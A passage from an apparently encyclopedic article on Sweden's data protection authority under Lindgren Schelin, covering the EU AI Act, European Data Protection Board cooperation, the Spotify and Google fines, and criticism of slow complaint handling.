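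### IMY's role in AI since she left

In 2021, Lindgren Schelin described IMY's work with other agencies to prepare for the EU's AI Act as particularly important. The EU adopted the act in 2024, after she had moved to the Coast Guard. The act sorts AI systems by risk. According to IMY's *AI*, both the act and the GDPR apply when an organisation uses personal data to develop or run an AI system.

IMY is unlikely to become the lead authority for the AI Act in Sweden. In autumn 2025 a government inquiry proposed giving main responsibility to the Post and Telecom Authority (PTS), which would also run a national AI sandbox. The trade association TechSverige welcomed the proposal in *A sigh of relief for new AI rules?* because it wanted to keep digital matters together. The AI Act reserves supervision of certain high-risk systems, including some used in policing and migration, for data protection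 authorities or bodies that meet the same conditions.

IMY has also begun to use AI itself. In *Integritetsskyddsmyndighetens AI-strategi* (2025), the agency reasoned that it needed practical experience to guide and inspect others credibly, so as many employees as possible should use AI in their work.

IMY's existing powers already give it a considerable role. In a speech on 14 April 2026, Leijonram (2026) described an investigation of Försäkringskassan, the social insurance agency, which had reportedly used machine learning to select parents for fraud checks when they claimed benefits for staying at home with a sick child. After IMY opened the case, Försäkringskassan stopped using the system and IMY closed the case. Leijonram expected more such cases. IMY has kept the sandbox and, with the Agency for Digital Government, written guidance for public bodies on generative AI.

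Leijonram was most concerned about decisions by public authorities. Swedish law allows agencies to make automated decisions without an official taking part. He thought this worked well when computers followed fixed rules, so that conditions A and B always led to result C. Generative AI works with probabilities, which makes it harder to guarantee that decisions are predictable and treat people equally. Keeping an official in charge reduces the problem but does not remove it, because inexperienced staff may trust the system's suggestions too much.

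The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and requires safeguards if national law permits them. Leijonram questioned whether Sweden has enough safeguards. Its Administrative Procedure Act gives people a right to reasons and to appeal, but not to specific information about how the automated decision-making works or to human review of a decision they object to. The government has so far considered the act sufficient. Svenskt Näringsliv wants the GDPR's restrictions on fully automated decisions removed. It is concerned with companies and their customers, who can often go elsewhere, whereas a parent claiming a state benefit has only one agency to apply to.

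## Sweden's seat in European data protection cooperation

Lindgren Schelin's authority had to interpret the GDPR together with its counterparts in other European countries. It helped write common guidelines, and it had to consult the other authorities concerned before ruling on a company with users across Europe.

### The European Data Protection Board

The European Data Protection Board began work on 25 May 2018, replacing an advisory group called the Article 29 Working Party. Its members are the head of one supervisory authority from each EU country and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Any member may send a representative instead. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein take part without a vote, as does the European Commission.

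The Board issues general guidelines on how to apply the GDPR, for example on what a company must hand over when customers ask to see their data. It gives opinions on draft laws and on certain measures that national authorities plan to take. It can also settle a dispute between authorities over a particular case, and its decision binds them. Guidelines and opinions need a simple majority. A binding decision needs two thirds of the members, but if they don't reach that by the deadline, a simple majority is enough, with the chair's vote breaking a tie.

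Andrea Jelinek of Austria chaired the Board until May 2023, when Anu Talus of Finland was elected to a five-year term, according to the EDPB's *Skydda enskilda personers digitala rättigheter* (2024).

Lindgren Schelin held Sweden's seat from the Board's first day until she left the authority. The public record documents only her membership, not how often she attended in person, what she argued, how she voted or whether she had any role in cooperation between the Nordic authorities.

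More is known about the agency's part, at least in recent years. In its *Årsredovisning 2025*, IMY called itself very active in the Board for its size. It belonged to almost all the working groups and chaired two. It spent about 7 per cent of its working time on European and other international cooperation. In 2018, it had spent about 5 per cent of its resources on European cooperation. But 2025 was two years after Lindgren Schelin left, so the report is weak evidence of how active Sweden was under her.

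### How the one-stop-shop works

Without a common procedure, a company active in ten countries could face ten investigations of the same conduct. Under the one-stop-shop, the authority in the country where the company has its main establishment, usually its European head office, leads the case. Other authorities are "concerned" if the company has an office in their country, the case substantially affects people there, or they have received a complaint. People can complain to the authority in their own country, which forwards the complaint to the lead authority.

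The lead authority investigates and sends the others a draft decision. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection", which must explain why the draft is wrong and what risk it poses. If none objects, the draft binds them all. If one does, the lead authority can send a revised draft, and the others then have two weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects the objection, the Board settles the dispute, and the lead authority must base its final decision on the Board's decision.

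Under a special rule, the authority that first received a complaint issues any rejection of it, so that the complainant can appeal to a court in their own country.

### Spotify and the right of access

IMY led the case against Spotify because the music streaming company has its main establishment in Sweden. All the other EU authorities were "concerned authorities" in the case. It dealt with the right of access, which lets people get a copy of their data and an explanation of how an organisation uses it.

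Three users asked Spotify for their data in 2018 and then complained to the Dutch, Austrian and Danish authorities. The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed the Austrian complaint on 18 January 2019, according to *Spotify gets fine of € 5 Million for GDPR violations* from EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations.

The Austrian complainant had used Spotify's download tool. Spotify divided its users' data into three sets, and the tool delivered only the first. IMY's *Final decision under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2023) found that he had wanted all his data and that Spotify had not made the division clear enough. Spotify argued that he could have asked customer service for more, but IMY considered this irrelevant because he would have had to know that there was more. IMY rejected his objection to the file format because both people and computers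 can read that format.

IMY had opened its investigation on 11 June 2019, at first only into Spotify's general routines, and added the three complaints in November 2020. It found that Spotify gave every user the same general explanation of why it used personal data, who received the data and how long it kept them. Users therefore could not tell which parts applied to them or check whether the processing was lawful. Spotify also described its technical log files in English by default, whatever language the user spoke.

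IMY had a draft decision by the end of 2022, and Spotify commented on it on 20 December. The draft then went to the other authorities, and the French authority objected. IMY revised it, Spotify responded to the new version in April 2023, and IMY issued the final decision on 12 June without the Board having to settle the dispute.

IMY fined Spotify 58 million kronor, roughly 1 per cent of the maximum of about 5.28 billion, which was based on the parent company's 2021 turnover of about 132 billion. It reasoned that the faults had lasted a long time, could affect many people and made it harder for them to use their other rights. But it considered the breaches of low seriousness overall. As far as it had established, they did not involve sensitive data, and it had received few complaints. Spotify had also worked extensively on its routines before the investigation began, when there was no detailed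 European guidance. The Board did not publish draft guidelines on the right of access until January 2022.

IMY reprimanded Spotify over the Dutch and Austrian complaints and ordered it to give the Austrian complainant the rest of his data. IMY found no fault in the Danish case, so the Danish authority rejected that complaint. The name of the official who made the Swedish decision is redacted in the published translation, so it is unclear whether Lindgren Schelin decided the case herself.

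The Administrative Court in Stockholm cut the fine to 40 million kronor because it found less extensive breaches than IMY had, according to the law firm CMS's guide *GDPR Enforcement in Sweden* (2026). Both sides appealed. On 3 June 2025 the Administrative Court of Appeal restored the full 58 million, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Court of Appeal upheld the SEK 58 million fine*. Spotify could still seek leave to appeal to the Supreme Administrative Court, but no ruling from that court is known.

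### The criticism of slow complaint handling

The Austrian complainant waited almost four and a half years for this decision. Swedish law allows a party to demand a decision once a case has taken more than six months. The authority then has four weeks to decide the case or formally refuse. He made such a demand after about three years, but IMY dismissed it, saying he was not a party because it had opened the investigation on its own initiative to examine Spotify's general routines.

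With noyb's support he appealed, and on 31 October 2022 the Administrative Court in Stockholm ruled in his favour. The judgment appears in a later ruling by the Supreme Administrative Court (Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen), *HFD 2023 Ref 49* (2023), which omits the company's name but matches the Spotify case in its dates and facts. The administrative court reasoned that he had complained to protect his own rights and could not lose them merely because IMY chose to handle his complaint as part of a wider investigation. The court therefore considered him a party with respect to his own complaint.

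noyb was too optimistic when it wrote in EDRi's *GDPR Rights in Sweden* that everyone in Sweden could now rely on this ruling. IMY appealed, and on 7 November 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court found that the Administrative Court of Appeal had been wrong to refuse to consider the appeal. By then IMY had decided the Spotify case, so the supreme court closed the matter without ruling on whether the complainant was a party.

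Most of the delay occurred in Sweden, so it is hard to blame on the one-stop-shop. The other authorities gave their views on the draft only in the last six months or so of the case. IMY's own chronology lists no questions to Spotify between October 2019 and November 2020, or between October 2021 and the draft in late 2022. Officials may have been analysing the answers during these periods, and the investigation had grown.

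Ten days after closing the Spotify matter, the Supreme Administrative Court ruled on two other cases that raised a broader question, whether complainants can appeal when IMY declines to do what they have asked. One man had complained that a bank refused to give him his data, and IMY had informed the bank of the complaint and closed the case. Another had complained about his neighbours' cameras, and IMY had found no evidence that they were processing personal data. Citing a precedent from 2010, IMY argued that complainants could not appeal such decisions because they had no legal effects. The court held in *Case no. 6193-22* (2023) that complainants can appeal, but the ruling does not oblige IMY to investigate every complaint fully.

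In June 2024 the Chief Parliamentary Ombudsman criticised IMY for failing to tell a complainant how to appeal a decision it had made on 28 April 2023, while Lindgren Schelin was still in charge. According to the Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *Question about the obligation of a public authority* (2024), IMY should have done so because the supreme court had already agreed to consider whether such decisions could be appealed.

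The dispute continued after she left. noyb (2024) accused IMY of often just forwarding complaints to the company concerned and closing them without investigating. Schrems said IMY seemed to confuse its role with that of the postal service. A first-instance court had accepted IMY's approach, and noyb appealed. The outcome is unknown.

A lack of money was probably part of the problem. The government raised the agency's grant by nearly 40 per cent from 2023, and IMY reported in its *Årsredovisning 2023* that handling times and backlogs had fallen in all its larger flows of cases from the middle of that year. But in 2025, when complaints doubled to about 7,700, IMY acknowledged "slow and passive" handling, which the Parliamentary Ombudsman and the Chancellor of Justice had criticised. It set up dedicated complaint units at the start of 2026.

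### Google, where Sweden acted alone

Datainspektionen had imposed a larger fine of 75 million kronor on Google on 11 March 2020, without using the one-stop-shop. People can ask a search engine to remove results for searches of their name if, for example, the information is inaccurate or irrelevant. In 2017, the authority had audited how Google handled such requests, as described in Europrivacy's *The Swedish Data Protection Authority imposes administrative fine on Google* (2020).

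The fine consisted of 25 million kronor for failing to properly follow the authority's earlier orders to remove results, and 50 million for telling website owners when Google removed links to their pages. Owners could then move a page to a new address, where the search engine would find it again. The lawyer Sofia Lysén said Google gave misleading information about this practice to people who asked for removals. Some might not have gone ahead if they had known that the website owner would find out. The practice may have affected up to 5,690 people.

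The one-stop-shop did not apply because the American company Google LLC, not its Irish subsidiary, was responsible for the search engine. The procedure requires a company to have a main establishment in the EU for the processing in question, not just offices there. Without one, there is no lead authority, and each country's authority can act on its own territory. Datainspektionen therefore had no duty to send a draft decision to the other authorities.

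Google had more success in court than Spotify. Edvardsen reports in *Swedish court rejects Google's appeal in RTBF case* that the Administrative Court in Stockholm upheld the 50 million kronor part of the fine but cut the 25 million part to 2 million. The court dismissed part of one complaint and found that in another case Google had complied without undue delay. An appeal court reduced the total again in November 2021, according to Digital Policy Alert's *IMY investigation of Google LLC*. CMS reports that the final fine was 50 million kronor.

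### The Board's positions on AI

The EDPB's most important statement on AI in these years was a joint opinion with the European Data Protection Supervisor, adopted on 18 June 2021, on the Commission's draft AI Act. The two bodies welcomed the aim of regulating AI by risk but wanted much broader prohibitions.

They called for a general ban on using AI to automatically recognise people in publicly accessible spaces, whether by face, gait, voice or other features. The Commission had proposed to ban only live identification by the police, with exceptions. The final 2024 act kept that narrower approach. Subject to safeguards, and if national law permits it, police may use live identification to look for certain victims and missing persons, prevent a terrorist attack or locate suspects of listed serious crimes. Police may also search recorded footage, under separate conditions.

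On some other points the act moved towards the opinion:

- The Board and the Supervisor wanted to ban all social scoring, meaning the rating of people by their behaviour or personal traits. The draft covered only public authorities. The final ban includes companies, but only where the score leads to unjustified or unrelated harmful treatment.
- They wanted to ban AI that infers emotions, with exceptions such as some health uses. The act bans it only at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
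- They wanted to ban sorting people by biometric data into groups based on ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation, or other grounds of discrimination. The act bans systems that use such data to infer race, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and a few other characteristics, but not gender.

They also proposed that data protection authorities should supervise the act. The final text largely leaves the choice to each country.

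The opinion may not have caused the changes, since the European Parliament and many civil society groups also campaigned for stricter rules. It also does not show what Lindgren Schelin herself thought. Five months earlier, her authority's privacy report had been more cautious, suggesting an inquiry into such technology rather than a general ban.

On 13 April 2023 the Board set up a task force on ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the American company OpenAI. Two weeks earlier, the Italian authority had temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and other authorities were considering action. OpenAI had no main establishment in the EU at the time, so this case, like the Google case, had no lead authority. The task force let the authorities exchange information and coordinate their investigations, but it could not fine OpenAI or decide whether ChatGPT was lawful. It published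 its preliminary views in May 2024, after Lindgren Schelin had moved to the Coast Guard.
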